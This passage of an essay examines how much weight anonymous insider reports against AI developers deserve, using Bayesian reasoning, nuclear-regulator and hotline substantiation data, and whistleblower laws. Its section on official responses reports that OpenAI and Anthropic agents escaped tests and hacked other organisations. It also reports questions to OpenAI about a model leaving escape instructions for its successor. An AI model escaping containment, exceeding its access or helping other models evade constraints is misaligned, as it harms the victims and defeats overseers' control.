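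Sources who have never spoken to each other can also be dependent because they share a worry. Suppose half of all teams are anxious, and each member of an anxious team has a 19% chance of wrongly reporting a lapse, compared with 1% in calm teams. The average is still 10%, so a single report keeps its likelihood ratio of 6. But the chance that two members of the same team both raise a false alarm is about 1.8%, rather than the 1% it would be if their errors were independent. Two reports together therefore have a ratio of about 20 instead of 36, and they raise the probability of a lapse to 0.69 instead of 0.80.

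Accounts gathered by the same reporter have a further problem, because she decides whom to call and whose answers to print. Mills had more than two dozen sources, but her readers don't know how many people she approached or how many of them were unworried. Some of her sources were outside the two companies. International Business Times' *AI Staffers at Anthropic and OpenAI Reportedly Warn* points out that her story doesn't name the employees, so readers can't check whether any of them had also spoken to the Times or Reuters.

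If 24 independent sources all reported the same lapse with a ratio of 6 each, the combined ratio would be more than a billion billion, which is more than any anonymous testimony deserves. Suppose instead that there is an even chance that the sources are independent or that they all got the story from one place and so count as one source. If two sources agree, the probability of a lapse is 0.49, as before. It is 0.43 if five agree and 0.40 if 24 agree, the same as for a single source. The probability falls because independent sources would probably have disagreed somewhere, so agreement among 24 people suggests a common origin. This assumes that the reporter printed every answer she got.

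Mills's sources, though, mostly said that many employees no longer believe the newest models can be safely released, rather than reporting a lapse. The number of sources matters more for this claim than for a report of a lapse, because if two dozen people express that fear, they have it even if they caught it from one another. Similarly, Fortune (2026) reports that two current Anthropic employees publicly confirmed some of what Coxon had said. One of them, Hubinger, agreed that people at the company earnestly believe AI could kill everyone. That is excellent evidence of what they believe, but almost no evidence about whether Anthropic skipped a test.

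News reports can also attribute an employee's personal view to his employer, and a reader who sees both versions might count one source as two. Financial Express wrote that Anthropic had warned of a more than 10% chance that AI could wipe out humanity within a decade. The figure was Hubinger's, and he had introduced it with "I personally think".

Agreement is stronger evidence when it comes from people with less in common. OpenAI and Anthropic employees don't attend the same internal meetings, although some, like Coxon, have worked at both companies. The outside security researchers in the Times story are even more independent. The security company Hacktron told OpenAI in July that it had found a way into the company's systems, and OpenAI's head of information security called it "pretty sad" that the researchers had gone to such lengths. He later apologised, and OpenAI paid them $6,500. The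 nonprofit Objective-See Foundation said its report of a different flaw made no progress until one of its researchers contacted people he knew at OpenAI.

As far as the story shows, neither group had seen the employees' emails or sat in their meetings, yet both described a company that was reluctant to hear bad news about its security. Their accounts aren't fully independent of the employees', because the same newspaper chose to print them all. They should still be stronger evidence that the company handles warnings badly than a third OpenAI tester's account would be. They add almost nothing on whether the company skipped a safety test, because neither group was in a position to observe one.

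## Allegation records in nuclear power and company hotlines

The worked examples so far use invented reporting rates. For firmer numbers, an observer can look at industries where someone routinely investigates allegations and tracks the substantiation rate, which is the share of investigated allegations that the investigators find supported.

### What the nuclear regulator does with an allegation

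The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) licenses reactors and other users of radioactive material. Its *Allegations Annual Reports* lists yearly accounts of the allegations the agency has handled, going back to 1999. The NRC defines an allegation as a claim of impropriety or inadequacy in the activities it regulates, "the validity of which has not been established". An unverified insider report that an AI developer skipped a safety test is the same kind of claim.

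The NRC received 261 allegations in 2024 and 268 the year before, according to its *Allegation Program Annual Trends Report Calendar Year 2024*. Each allegation typically contains one to three concerns. Depending on the concern, the NRC may send inspectors, ask the plant's owner to respond, or open an investigation, which can take up to a year. Its Office of Investigations opened 90 cases and closed 98 in the 2025 fiscal year, according to Morgan Lewis' *NRC Investigations Are on the Rise* (2026), so most allegations probably don't get a full investigation.

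From 2020 to 2024, the NRC substantiated about 22% of the concerns about reactors and 47% of those about materials licensees, a mixed group that includes hospitals, fuel plants and sellers of products such as smoke detectors. In 2024 alone, the figures were 18% and 39%, though some of the materials cases were still open. Part of the gap may be because claims about materials licensees are easier to check. For example, an inspector can quickly find out whether an online shop has a licence to sell radioactive gunsights.

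The share of recent allegations that the NRC has substantiated is provisional while some cases are still open. NRC's *Reactor Allegations by CY Received* (2026) shows 40 allegations about the Columbia Generating Station, a plant in Washington State, between January 2022 and May 2026. The NRC had substantiated at least one concern in eight of them (*Reactor Allegations Substantiated by CY Received*, 2026) and was still evaluating four in June (*Reactor Open Allegations by CY Received*, 2026). The plant's rate is now 20%, and it would rise to 30% if the NRC substantiated a concern in all four open cases.

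Not all of these allegations come from insiders, either. In 2024, companies reported 48% of the concerns about wrongdoing, meaning deliberate or careless violations of the rules. A company has often looked into its own violation before reporting it, so its reports should prove correct more often than an employee's accusation. The 22% rate may therefore be too high for employees, but the NRC gives no separate rate for them.

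### What company hotlines find

Company hotlines supply far more cases. NAVEX sells systems that companies use to collect complaints, and its *Whistleblowing & Incident Management Benchmark Report 2026* (2026) covers 2.37 million reports to 4,052 organisations in 2025. The median substantiation rate was 44% overall, 50% for reports from people who gave their names and 34% for anonymous reports.

NAVEX has a commercial interest in showing that hotlines produce credible reports, and its counting rules raise the substantiation rate. A report counts as substantiated if it proves even partly correct, and the calculation leaves out cases with too little information to decide. If a company received 120 reports, upheld 44, rejected 56 and couldn't decide the other 20, its rate would be 44% by NAVEX's method, but only 37% of all reports would have been upheld.

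The company that receives a complaint usually also judges it, and companies seem to judge very differently. A tenth of the organisations in NAVEX's data upheld 8% of reports or fewer, and another tenth upheld at least 83%. Some of this spread comes from organisations with few reports, but some probably comes from different standards of proof.

### Unsubstantiated is not false

A substantiation rate depends on the investigators as well as the reports. If they confirm 60% of true allegations and wrongly uphold 2% of false ones, a rate of 22% means that about 34% of the allegations were true. If they confirm only 40% of the true ones, the same rate means that about 53% were true. (These detection rates are illustrative, since nobody knows the real ones.)

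An investigation's findings can depend on whom the investigators interview, as they did at the Saint Lucie nuclear plant in Florida. Allegations from people at the site rose from four in 2023 to 20 in 2024, and many concerned a "chilled" work environment, where staff are afraid to raise safety concerns. One NRC team interviewed 12 people from four departments and concluded that they felt free to speak. A specialist team then interviewed about 75 people in the operations department and found that most operators were unwilling to take nuclear safety concerns to their superiors because of how senior managers had behaved. The NRC substantiated the allegation, but might not have done so if it had stopped after the first 12 interviews.

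The record on retaliation is even harder to interpret. By the end of April 2025, the NRC had not substantiated any of the 2024 complaints that an employer had punished someone for raising a safety concern. This is almost no evidence that the people who complained were wrong, because most of the complaints that warranted investigation were still open. Among the closed complaints that had met the NRC's minimum criteria, 83% had ended because the person withdrew before the agency reached a conclusion.

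The gap between named and anonymous hotline reports could have a similar cause. An investigator can ask a named employee which log she meant, but only 31% of anonymous reporters at the median organisation returned to the system to follow up. Suppose investigators confirm 90% of true named reports and 60% of true anonymous ones, and never uphold a false one. Then the rates of 50% and 34% imply that about 56% of the named reports and 57% of the anonymous ones were true. The gap probably reflects a mixture of how often reports are true and how easily they can be confirmed, but an observer shouldn't assume that anonymous employees are wrong more often just because investigators uphold fewer of their reports.

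Investigators' opinions of the reporter may also affect the rate. *Are Secondhand Internal Whistleblowing Reports Credible?* (CLS Blue Sky Blog, 2019) describes an analysis of more than two million hotline reports, in which companies were 47.7% more likely to uphold secondhand reports than firsthand ones. This seems at first to contradict the earlier calculation, where each retelling weakened the claim about the GPT-4 test in India.

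The two findings involve different comparisons. Retelling weakens a report of a given event, and Welch (2020), in *The value of whistleblowing and hotline reporting*, agrees that a firsthand account of that event is probably more accurate. But hotlines receive accounts of different events from people who chose to call. Compliance officers told Welch that firsthand reports are more often frivolous or personally motivated, and that people who pass on someone else's story have usually done some checking first. Fear also keeps some victims with valid complaints from calling.

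Managers may uphold secondhand reports more often partly because they like the reporters' motives, so the higher rate doesn't prove that the reports were more accurate. *Not just hearsay and rumor*, by Stubben, Burris and colleagues, describes the same pattern as managers finding secondhand reports more credible. Harvard Business Review's *Leaders Find Hearsay More Credible Than Firsthand Reports* (2025) adds that managers saw these reporters as trying to help. I would still discount hearsay when the claim is about one particular test.

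### A rate is not a likelihood ratio

An allegation can be evidence that a fault exists even if investigators uphold fewer than half of such allegations. Suppose they uphold 40%, and an observer's prior probability of the fault is 0.10. If she treated the 40% as odds of 2 to 3 and multiplied her prior odds by 2/3, her probability would fall to 0.07. She would be wrongly counting the complaint as evidence against the fault it alleges.

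The 40% rate is a posterior, the probability that the fault exists given a report of that class, assuming the investigators were right. It doesn't measure how strong the evidence is. To find the likelihood ratio, which does, she also needs to know how common the fault is at comparable sites, whether or not anyone complained. If 10% of those sites have it, a report raises the odds from 1:9 to 2:3, so the likelihood ratio is 6.

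Counting cases confirms this. Among 1,000 sites, 100 have the fault, and 20 of those produce a report. The other 900 produce 30 reports. Investigators uphold 20 of the 50 reports, or 40%. But a site with the fault is six times as likely to produce a report as a site without it (20% versus 3.3%).

The table applies the same calculation to the real substantiation rates, with three invented figures for how common the fault is.

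| Class of report | Share upheld | Ratio if 2% of sites have the fault | Ratio if 10% do | Ratio if 20% do |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NRC, reactors (2020–2024) | 22% | 14 | 2.5 | 1.1 |
| NAVEX, anonymous (2025) | 34% | 25 | 4.6 | 2.1 |
| NRC, materials (2020–2024) | 47% | 43 | 8.0 | 3.5 |
| NAVEX, named (2025) | 50% | 49 | 9.0 | 4.0 |

Neither the NRC nor NAVEX publishes figures for how common the fault is, and those figures matter more here than the differences between the classes. A specific fault is usually rarer than "some problem somewhere", so if investigators uphold specific and vague allegations equally often, the specific ones are much stronger evidence.

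The 40% figure is right only for an observer whose prior was 10%. An observer who thinks a developer is better or worse than average should apply the ratio to her own prior.

If she does start from 40%, she must not multiply by the ratio of 6 again, because the 40% already accounts for somebody having complained. She should adjust only for what sets this report apart from others in its class. For example, if true reports come with a document three times as often as false ones, a document raises the probability from 40% to 67%.

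### Choosing the reference class

The reference class is the group of past cases that the observer compares the new case with, and a careless choice can give her almost any answer. Across all the reports in NAVEX's data, organisations upheld 69% of those about product quality and safety, 64% about health and safety, 32% about discrimination and 16% about retaliation. If 10% of comparable sites have the fault, these figures imply likelihood ratios from about 20 for product safety down to 1.7 for retaliation. Someone who likes the developer could classify the tester's complaint under "disgruntled employees", while a critic could choose "product safety".

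One sensible way to choose a category is by what an investigator would have to prove. Retaliation requires proof of a manager's motive, which is rarely recorded. Product safety is the closer match, because an investigator can check a log to see whether a test was skipped. But 69% is probably too high for an accusation against management, since only 18% of product safety reports were anonymous and many may be routine notices of a defect that nobody disputes.

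For an employee's allegation that a developer skipped a particular test, I would start with a 20% to 50% probability that it is true. If 10% of releases involve such a lapse, this implies a likelihood ratio between about 2 and 9. The anonymous tester in the constructed case moved the odds on a lapse by a factor of 5.8, which is within that range. This is mildly reassuring about the invented numbers, though many others would also fit such a wide range.

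### Do many complaints mean a bad company?

An observer may also want to know what the number of complaints implies about a company's general standards. More reports could mean more problems, in which case lawsuits and fines should follow, or they could mean that managers hear about problems in time to fix them. *Evidence on the Use and Efficacy of Internal Whistleblowing Systems* (Stubben and Welch, 2020) tested this with nearly two million reports to more than 1,000 listed US companies. It used regressions to compare each company's reports with its later fines and lawsuits, controlling for other differences between companies.

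Companies with more internal reports had fewer material lawsuits and smaller fines. *Internal Whistleblowing's Counterintuitive Impact on Lawsuits and Settlements* (CLS Blue Sky Blog, 2018), the researchers' summary of an earlier version of the study, reports that a one-standard-deviation increase in hotline use was associated with 6.9% fewer pending lawsuits over the next three years and 20.4% less in settlements.

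The study doesn't prove that hotlines prevent lawsuits, because well-run companies may both encourage complaints and avoid lawsuits. More than half of the reports were about personnel matters, and only 8.1% concerned workplace safety. Still, the study is a good reason not to treat a large number of internal complaints as evidence against a developer.

Complaints to an outside authority may need to be read differently, since some of the people who make them have given up on their employer. The NRC looks more closely at any reactor site where allegations from workers far exceed the median, after allowing for the size of the workforce. Two sites met that test in 2024. At Saint Lucie, the NRC found the chilled environment. At Quad Cities in Illinois, where allegations had risen from three to 11, it interviewed 179 people and found that staff could raise concerns adequately. The surge in allegations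 justified inspecting both sites, but inferring a chilled environment from the surge alone would have been wrong at Quad Cities.

### How far the figures carry over to AI

AI developers have no comparable public record, and the nuclear record is an imperfect guide to them. NRC inspectors can enter a plant, interview its staff and compare what they find with binding rules. An allegation about an AI test may concern a voluntary promise so vague that investigators who had every log would still disagree about whether the company broke it. I therefore expect a smaller share of allegations against AI developers to be substantiated, even if the employees were just as accurate.

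Press reports are also selected differently, because a hotline records every complaint but a newspaper prints only a few. If 40 of 100 allegations are true, and reporters check carefully and print 30% of the true ones and 10% of the false ones, two-thirds of the published stories are true. If reporters can't check, and false stories tend to be more dramatic, they might print 10% of the true ones and 20% of the false ones, and then only a quarter of the published stories are true. The observer can't tell from hotline data which case is closer to reality. She would need someone to follow up a newspaper's past stories about AI developers and count how many turned out to be true.

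A useful allegation record for AI would begin with the categories that the NRC updates every month: allegations received, still open, substantiated, and acted on. It should separate employees' allegations from those of other sources, and include cases that were withdrawn or had too little information. Transparency International's *Monitoring Internal Whistleblowing Systems* also proposes indicators of whether staff know about and trust the channel, which would help an observer interpret a low count.

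Even that would give only the posterior. Calculating a likelihood ratio would also require checking releases that nobody had complained about, which the random inspections that protect testers from retaliation would already do. Suppose inspectors chose 50 releases at random and found a lapse in five, and separately upheld 40% of allegations. The best estimate of the ratio would be 6. But with a sample of only 50, the true share of releases with a lapse could plausibly be anywhere from 3% to 22%, so the ratio could be anywhere from about 2 to 20. There are so few frontier releases each year that it would take several years to narrow this range much.

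The NRC doesn't publish allegation figures for most small materials licensees, because an employer at a small site could work out who had complained. Whoever kept a record of allegations about AI developers would probably have to pool the developers' figures for the same reason.

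## How laws and regulators act on unproven reports

The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission looks into allegations before it knows whether they are true, and it substantiates only a minority of those about reactors. Looking into them is still worthwhile, because an authority needs much less confidence to ask for a document than to impose a fine. A regulator and a judge who both put the probability of a lapse at 0.39 could therefore be right to respond differently.

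### How probable a lapse has to be

An inquiry is justified when the probability of a lapse, multiplied by the loss the inquiry would avert if there was one, exceeds the cost of the inquiry. For example, if demanding a test log costs 1 unit and catching a lapse saves 20, the demand is worthwhile when the probability of a lapse is above 5%.

For a penalty, the authority has to compare two possible mistakes. If the probability of a lapse is p, a fine punishes an innocent company with probability 1 − p, and leniency spares a guilty one with probability p. If a wrongful penalty is nine times as bad as a missed one, the authority should impose it only when

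p > 9 × (1 − p)

which means when p is above 0.90. The jurist William Blackstone held that it is better for ten guilty people to escape than for one innocent person to suffer, which gives almost the same answer, 10/11 or 0.91. American civil courts usually ask only whether a claim is more likely true than not. That treats the two mistakes as equally bad and puts the threshold at 0.50.

The table applies this reasoning to four responses, with illustrative stakes.

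| Response | Stakes | Threshold | Justified at 0.10? | Justified at 0.39? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Demand the test log | Costs 1, saves 20 | 0.05 | Yes | Yes |
| Send inspectors to interview staff | Costs 5, saves 20 | 0.25 | No | Yes |
| Delay the release until the developer reruns the test | A needless delay is as bad as a missed lapse | 0.50 | No | No |
| Fine the developer | A wrongful fine is nine times as bad as a missed one | 0.90 | No | No |

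The anonymous tester's report in the constructed case raised the probability of a lapse from 0.10 to 0.39. The observer should now want somebody to read the log and interview the staff, but she should oppose a fine. Punishment requires a higher probability than an inquiry does, so she should disagree both with critics who demand immediate punishment and with defenders who say an unproven report deserves no response.

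Given these stakes, a regulator should demand the log even at the prior of 0.10, before anyone has complained. This supports making routine requests to every developer, which would also help protect testers from retaliation. The tester's report then matters mainly for deciding whether to send inspectors, which is more expensive.

A log with no run on the released model would raise the probability of a lapse only to 0.90, the threshold for a fine, so the regulator should still check whether another team ran the test. If the log does show a run, the regulator has little reason to ask further questions.

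The saving of 20 holds only if the inquiry would always find a real lapse. If investigators would confirm only 60% of real lapses, the expected saving falls to 12 and the threshold rises from 0.05 to about 0.08. A letter that the company can answer with generalities might expose one lapse in ten, so the expected saving would be 2 and the threshold 0.50. An inquiry that takes little effort can therefore still be a poor use of time if nobody has to answer it properly.

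### California's SB 53

Whistleblower laws also use different standards at different stages. They protect an employee who has good reason to believe what she reports, and leave investigators and courts to determine whether it is true.

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) applies to frontier developers, meaning those that train a model with more than 10^26 computing operations. They may not retaliate against a "covered employee" for certain disclosures, or use a contract to prevent those disclosures. The law has been in force since 1 January 2026, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Worker protection regulation in Act on frontier artificial intelligence models*.

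A covered employee is one "responsible for assessing, managing, or addressing risk of critical safety incidents". Such incidents include losing control of a model, when this causes death or injury. Someone who tests a model's ability to carry out cyberattacks very probably qualifies, but a pretraining researcher such as Jacob Coxon might not. The definition doesn't mention former employees, who have made many of the best-known reports about OpenAI.

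Earlier drafts of California's AI law covered more people. According to a late analysis by the California Legislature, amendments removed contractors and cut the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million. Winshell's (2025) headline, *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections*, seems too harsh for safety testers, who kept their protection, but it is fair for many of their colleagues.

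The employee needs "reasonable cause to believe" that her information discloses one of two things. This standard depends on what she knew when she spoke. A tester who checks a log and correctly finds no record of a test should meet the standard, even if investigators later find that another team had run the test.

One ground is that the developer's activities pose a "specific and substantial danger" to public health or safety from a catastrophic risk. The law defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a single incident will kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause more than $1 billion in damage. The incident must involve a model giving expert-level help with a weapon of mass destruction, escaping its developer's or user's control, or committing a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight. An employee who knows only that her team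 skipped a test would struggle to show a danger of that size.

The other ground suits her much better. It covers violations of the California law's transparency rules, which require large frontier developers (those with more than $500 million in annual revenue) to publish a safety framework and comply with it. If the developer promised a test in its framework and never ran it, it broke the law whether or not the model was dangerous.

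This partly answers the complaint in the 2024 open letter that whistleblower laws protect only reports of illegal conduct. Sayidali, Ganz and Koch (2026) repeat that complaint in *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try* as a reason for new federal legislation. Even in California, a company can reduce its legal exposure by promising less in its safety framework, since it doesn't breach the framework by skipping a test the framework never mentioned.

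Employees outside the safety teams can still report violations under California's general whistleblower law, which SB 53 leaves intact. But they lack SB 53's protection for reporting a catastrophic danger that breaks no law.

SB 53 protects disclosures to the state's Attorney General, a federal authority, the employee's superiors and covered colleagues who have the power to investigate. This part of the law does not cover disclosures to reporters, through whom most insider reports reach outside observers.

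Large developers must also let covered employees report anonymously inside the company. The employee needs only to believe "in good faith" that her information indicates a danger or violation, an easier standard than reasonable cause. The company must update her monthly on its investigation and share the reports quarterly with its officers and directors, except any she has accused. Under such a rule, a director would be less likely to learn of a "breach" from an employee who took her aside after a meeting, as happened with the GPT-4 test in India.

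Retaliation is hard to prove. Sayidali and colleagues give the example of a senior safety executive whom OpenAI fired in January 2026, weeks after she objected to a product launch. The company said her departure had nothing to do with her objections and accused her of misconduct, which she denies. SB 53 makes such cases easier for the employee. An employee must show that her disclosure more likely than not contributed to the firing. The developer must then prove by "clear and convincing evidence" that it would have fired her anyway. The law doesn't define that standard as a number, but if a judge requires a 75% probability and finds the company's explanation 60% likely, the employee wins.

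Only the Attorney General can seek a penalty for violations of the transparency rules, up to $1 million per violation. That is at most 0.2% of the annual revenue of a developer large enough to face it. Requiring 90% confidence before imposing a fine makes sense if a wrongful fine is nine times as bad as a missed one. That may not be true for a fine of this size, so a civil court's lower threshold is easier to defend here than it would be for an order shutting the company down.

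Starting in January 2027, the Attorney General must publish aggregated information each year about the employee reports the office has reviewed. This could start a record of allegations for AI. But the law doesn't require the office to publish the share of reports that were substantiated, and it exempts the reports themselves from public records requests.

### The European tool and the American bill

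The European Union has a more direct route to the regulator. People with a professional connection to the provider of a general-purpose AI model can use the European Commission's *AI Act Whistleblower Tool* to report to the AI Office, the part of the Commission that enforces the AI Act for such models. The office can use the tool to ask an anonymous source further questions, according to the Law Society of Ireland's *EU sets up whistleblower tool for AI Act*. This should make anonymous reports easier to confirm.

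eucrim's *Commission Launches AI Act Whistleblower Tool* explains that the EU's Whistleblower Directive did not automatically cover reports about the AI Act until 2 August 2026, so most people who used the Commission's whistleblower tool before then had to rely on confidentiality. The European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026) reports that the AI Office and national authorities began enforcing the Act on the same date.

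The EU's Whistleblower Directive protects people who had reasonable grounds to believe their information was true when they reported it, and it counts reasonable suspicions as information. Under limited conditions, such as an imminent danger to the public or a regulator's failure to act, it also protects people who go to the press. The EU's AI Act requires providers of the most capable models to carry out and document evaluations, so a missing log could breach the Act even if somebody ran the test.

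The United States has no comparable federal law for AI employees. Senator Chuck Grassley and five colleagues from both parties introduced the *AI Whistleblower Protection Act* on 15 May 2025, and it went to the Senate Committee on Health, Education, Labor, and Pensions. Grassley's office reports in *Support Grows for AI Whistleblower Protection Act* that 22 groups later sent a letter to the committee's chairman.

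The bill would cover current and former employees and independent contractors who "reasonably believe" that they are reporting a security vulnerability or violation. Legal 500's *Congress Weighs Federal AI Whistleblower Protections For Tech Industry Insiders* (2026) explains that a violation would include a company's failure to respond appropriately to a specific danger to public safety, which would help employees whose concerns involve no broken rule. According to Legisletter's *S. 1792*, employees could report to Congress, the Justice Department or their own superiors, and those who suffered retaliation could get their jobs back with double back pay.

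In late September 2026, Grassley tried to pass the bill by unanimous consent. This procedure is quick, but a single senator can stop it by objecting, as KUNC's *Senate leaves a lot undone as it wraps up its work* (2026) explains. The bill was still pending on 5 November. If it doesn't pass before the current Congress ends in early January, its supporters will have to reintroduce it.

| | SB 53 (California) | Whistleblower Directive (EU) | AI Whistleblower Protection Act (US) |
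|---|---|---|---|
| Protects | Employees responsible for critical safety risks | People who learned of a breach through their work | Current and former employees and contractors |
| What they must believe | Reasonable cause to believe in a catastrophic danger or a violation | Reasonable grounds to believe the information is true | Reasonable belief in a vulnerability or violation |
| Status in late 2026 | In force since 1 January 2026 | Covers the AI Act since 2 August 2026 | Pending in the Senate |

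None of the three requires the employee to be right or allows an authority to punish the company on her word alone. An outside observer can therefore treat a protected report as a reason for somebody to investigate, but its legal protection is not a sign that investigators believed it.

### What authorities did after insider reports

The White House responded mildly to the Washington Post's story about the hurried GPT-4o tests. In the story, as the Sun Journal printed it, a spokeswoman said that companies had made voluntary commitments on safety testing, which President Biden expected them to keep.

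On 22 July 2024, five US senators led by Brian Schatz of Hawaii asked Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, whether the company would honour its promise to devote 20% of its computing power to safety research, whether it would enforce its non-disparagement agreements, and whether it would let government agencies test its next major model before release. Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, replied at the end of the month that the company followed rigorous safety procedures at every stage, and repeated the 20% promise. Altman announced that OpenAI was arranging early access to its next model for the US AI Safety Institute, a government body.

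OpenAI's reply gave little evidence about whether a week had been long enough to test GPT-4o. The company would probably have described its procedures in much the same way whether or not the testing had been adequate, so the likelihood ratio is close to 1. The reply was still useful because it put several promises on record, which a later insider could compare with the company's conduct.

The same letter might get a more informative answer today. Under SB 53, a frontier developer may not make a materially false or misleading statement about how it manages catastrophic risk, unless the statement was reasonable and made in good faith. A guilty company would therefore have more reason to avoid a specific denial, so such a denial would be more believable.

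In 2026, the larger official responses mostly followed incidents that the companies had disclosed themselves. After OpenAI and Anthropic reported that their agents had escaped from tests and hacked other organisations, 51 House Democrats signed two letters to the companies and asked for hearings (Stanciuc, 2026, *House Democrats want answers from OpenAI and Anthropic*). OpenAI received 23 questions, including whether a model had left instructions to help the next model escape its constraints (Stanciuc, 2026, *Congress sends OpenAI 23 questions and a 24 August deadline*). The Democrats also wanted the chief executives to testify under oath, but as the minority party they needed Mike Johnson, the Republican Speaker, to arrange it.

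The Senate inquiry had a similar origin. Senator Josh Hawley began investigating OpenAI over the Hugging Face attack in September, as Axios reported in *OpenAI faces Senate probe into Hugging Face breach*. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which acts against companies that deceive consumers, has a wider inquiry into OpenAI, Anthropic and other developers. An FTC official confirmed this to Reuters on 30 September. But that inquiry began before OpenAI disclosed the attack, according to Axios' *FTC probes OpenAI, Anthropic over AI safety*, so the disclosure can't have prompted it.

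The public evidence doesn't establish what prompted the FTC's inquiry. An insider may have gone to the agency in confidence, or the agency may have started the inquiry for its own reasons, so an observer shouldn't count it as confirmation of any particular employee's report. Because the inquiry covers the whole industry, it exposes potential sources less than an investigation of one company would.

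Insider reports have had more influence on what legislators say. Blackburn (2026) opened *Americans Are Raising the Alarm on AI Harms* with Coxon's resignation, then used the disclosed attacks to argue that Congress should act. After Axios's 24 November story on employees' fears about unreleased models, Representative Greg Casar said the public deserved to hear from these employees directly. Schatz called putting off action until next year "absolutely indefensible", according to International Business Times.

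Casar's suggestion is a reasonable response to that kind of report. Most of the employees had expressed judgements and forecasts, and a committee could ask each of them what they had seen. Private interviews would be a safer start, since a televised hearing would identify people who had spoken anonymously.

Congress may soon have more power to get answers. Democrats won majorities in both chambers in November, and *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that their oversight plans include how AI companies disclose safety incidents. Senator Ed Markey has joked about how many subpoenas they will issue. A subpoena for a dated test log is far more likely to expose a lapse than a letter asking for reassurance, so it is worth using even when the insider's report is much less likely to be true.

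Disclosed incidents have prompted more action than unproven reports because legislators can cite them without having to defend an anonymous source. OpenAI's admission that its agents attacked Hugging Face, for example, makes the attack nearly certain. Buchanan's *AI Legislative Status*, a law firm's summary from the summer, names the escape of OpenAI's models as a reason that Congress might finally pass AI rules. But a legislature that waits for incidents will overlook lapses that have not yet caused harm, which are the easiest to correct.

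### Making the claim checkable

An observer who can't see the log could learn nearly as much from a trustworthy auditor who can. Suppose the auditor is right 95% of the time about whether the log shows a run. In the constructed case, the tester's report had raised the probability of a missing run to 0.40. If the auditor then said the run was missing, the probability of a lapse would rise from 0.39 to 0.84, and if the auditor said it was there, that probability would fall to 0.08. Either result would be more useful than several more anonymous interviews.

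The prospect of an audit also makes a company's denials more informative. In the example based on Microsoft's denial, a guilty company would issue a specific denial with probability 0.30 and an innocent company with probability 0.90, so the denial lowered the probability of a lapse from 0.40 to 0.18. If a likely audit reduced a guilty company's probability of issuing that denial to 0.05, the same denial would lower the probability of a lapse to about 0.04. An honest developer can therefore benefit from the prospect of an audit even if auditors never examine the disputed test.

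An auditor can do this only with access to the right records and permission to publish the answer. Andrew Strait of the Ada Lovelace Institute, a research body in London, said in the GPT-4o story that outsiders had "no meaningful assurances" that companies were faithfully following their internal policies. According to an analysis by the California State Assembly, an early version of SB 53 would have required annual outside audits of whether developers complied with their own safety protocols. The audits would have started in 2030 to give enough auditors time to enter the field. Legislators removed the requirement before passing the law.

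Illinois has its own audit law for frontier developers, but Congress may override it. The FRONTIER Act, introduced in the House in July 2026, would make developers submit to review by independent verification organisations. Saxena (2026), in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*, reports that it would also replace the frontier safety laws of Illinois, California and New York with federal rules. Lori Trahan, who co-wrote the draft behind the bill, has since been reworking it. Lau and colleagues, citing Politico, write that her new version would override only state laws less strict than the federal one. Illinois's audit requirements could then survive if they were stricter. Her Republican co-author, Jay Obernolte, had not agreed to the changes by 1 December.

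The companies have also made voluntary pledges. In September, in his essay *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, committed the company to embedded evaluators, outsiders who work inside a developer with access to its systems and staff. Altman said OpenAI would match this, and in November it signed agreements with four organisations. An embedded evaluator could notice a skipped test the same week, while an auditor might arrive months later and find only what the company had kept. Under OpenAI's current terms, however, none of the four is assigned to check whether the company keeps its safety commitments, and Apollo can't freely publish what OpenAI employees tell it.

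On 30 November, Amodei asked Congress to require embedded evaluators and to let the government temporarily halt the development of a model that has become too powerful to contain, according to The Business Times' *‘Beyond our control’*. Ordering a halt would need a much higher threshold than using evaluators. In the same essay, he called a six-week delay "very substantial" for a company whose American rivals are rarely more than a few months behind. Under such a law, an insider's unverified report could justify sending an evaluator to read the log the same afternoon, but by itself it would rarely justify a halt.

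### Objections to acting early

A low threshold means that many inquiries will involve innocent companies. When the probability of a lapse is exactly 0.05, 19 in 20 cases involve no lapse. This is acceptable if the inquiry is a confidential request for a log, but a public announcement can hurt a company's reputation and share price whatever the log shows. If publicity raises the total burden of an inquiry from 1 to 5, the threshold rises from 0.05 to 0.25. Authorities should therefore begin with confidential inquiries. The laws also give little protection to people who lie, since a person who invents an allegation has no reasonable cause to believe it, and the EU's Directive requires member states to penalise people who knowingly report false information.

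Developers have some reason to worry about trade secrets, because a test log can reveal how a model works or how to misuse it. SB 53 sends reports to officials, who must strongly consider trade secrets and security before sharing the reports. Developers may also black out parts of the documents they publish if they explain why, as far as they safely can, and keep the full version for five years. These rules protect the company well but give the public little information. An auditor could help by publishing one sentence, such as "the log shows a complete run on the released model", which reveals almost nothing of commercial value.

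Competitors might also exploit the system, for example by encouraging a rival's former employee to complain. Their motive is a reason to lower the report's likelihood ratio, but it doesn't change what an inspector finds in the log. Europe's rules make anonymous abuse somewhat harder, because people without a professional connection to a provider have to use a separate channel, the European Commission's *AI Act complaints tool*, which requires them to identify themselves. Routine audits of every developer would further reduce what a competitor could gain, since a company that provoked an inquiry into its rival would face the same inspection.

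A regulator may receive more reports than it can investigate. Suppose it receives 200 in a year and can investigate 50. Twenty have a 0.50 probability of being right, 60 have 0.20, and the other 120 have 0.05. If the regulator chose at random, it could expect to find seven lapses, assuming that it recognised every real one. If it took the most probable first, it could expect to find 16. It would then reach its limit partway through the reports at 0.20, so its working threshold would be 0.20 instead of 0.05.

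California's law requires the state's Office of Emergency Services to review the safety incidents that developers report, but lets it choose whether to review reports from the public. The EU promises whistleblowers feedback within three months, or six in exceptional cases, so the AI Office can't leave even the weakest reports unanswered. Insiders seem unlikely to overload regulators with reports for now, since the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission handles fewer than 300 allegations a year for an entire industry and there are only a handful of frontier developers. A shortage of inspectors who can read a test log is more likely to be the bottleneck.

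## How the public judges claims that are never settled

Most people who read that a developer skipped a safety test may never learn whether it did, because official inquiries can take a year and California exempts employees' reports from public records requests. They form opinions anyway, and psychologists have studied such opinions for decades, mostly using invented politicians, scientists and neighbours. None of the experiments described here involved an AI developer or a whistleblower, and none varied whether the accuser was anonymous or had documents, so they are only indirect evidence about how people judge insider reports.

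### Questions, denials and "allegedly"

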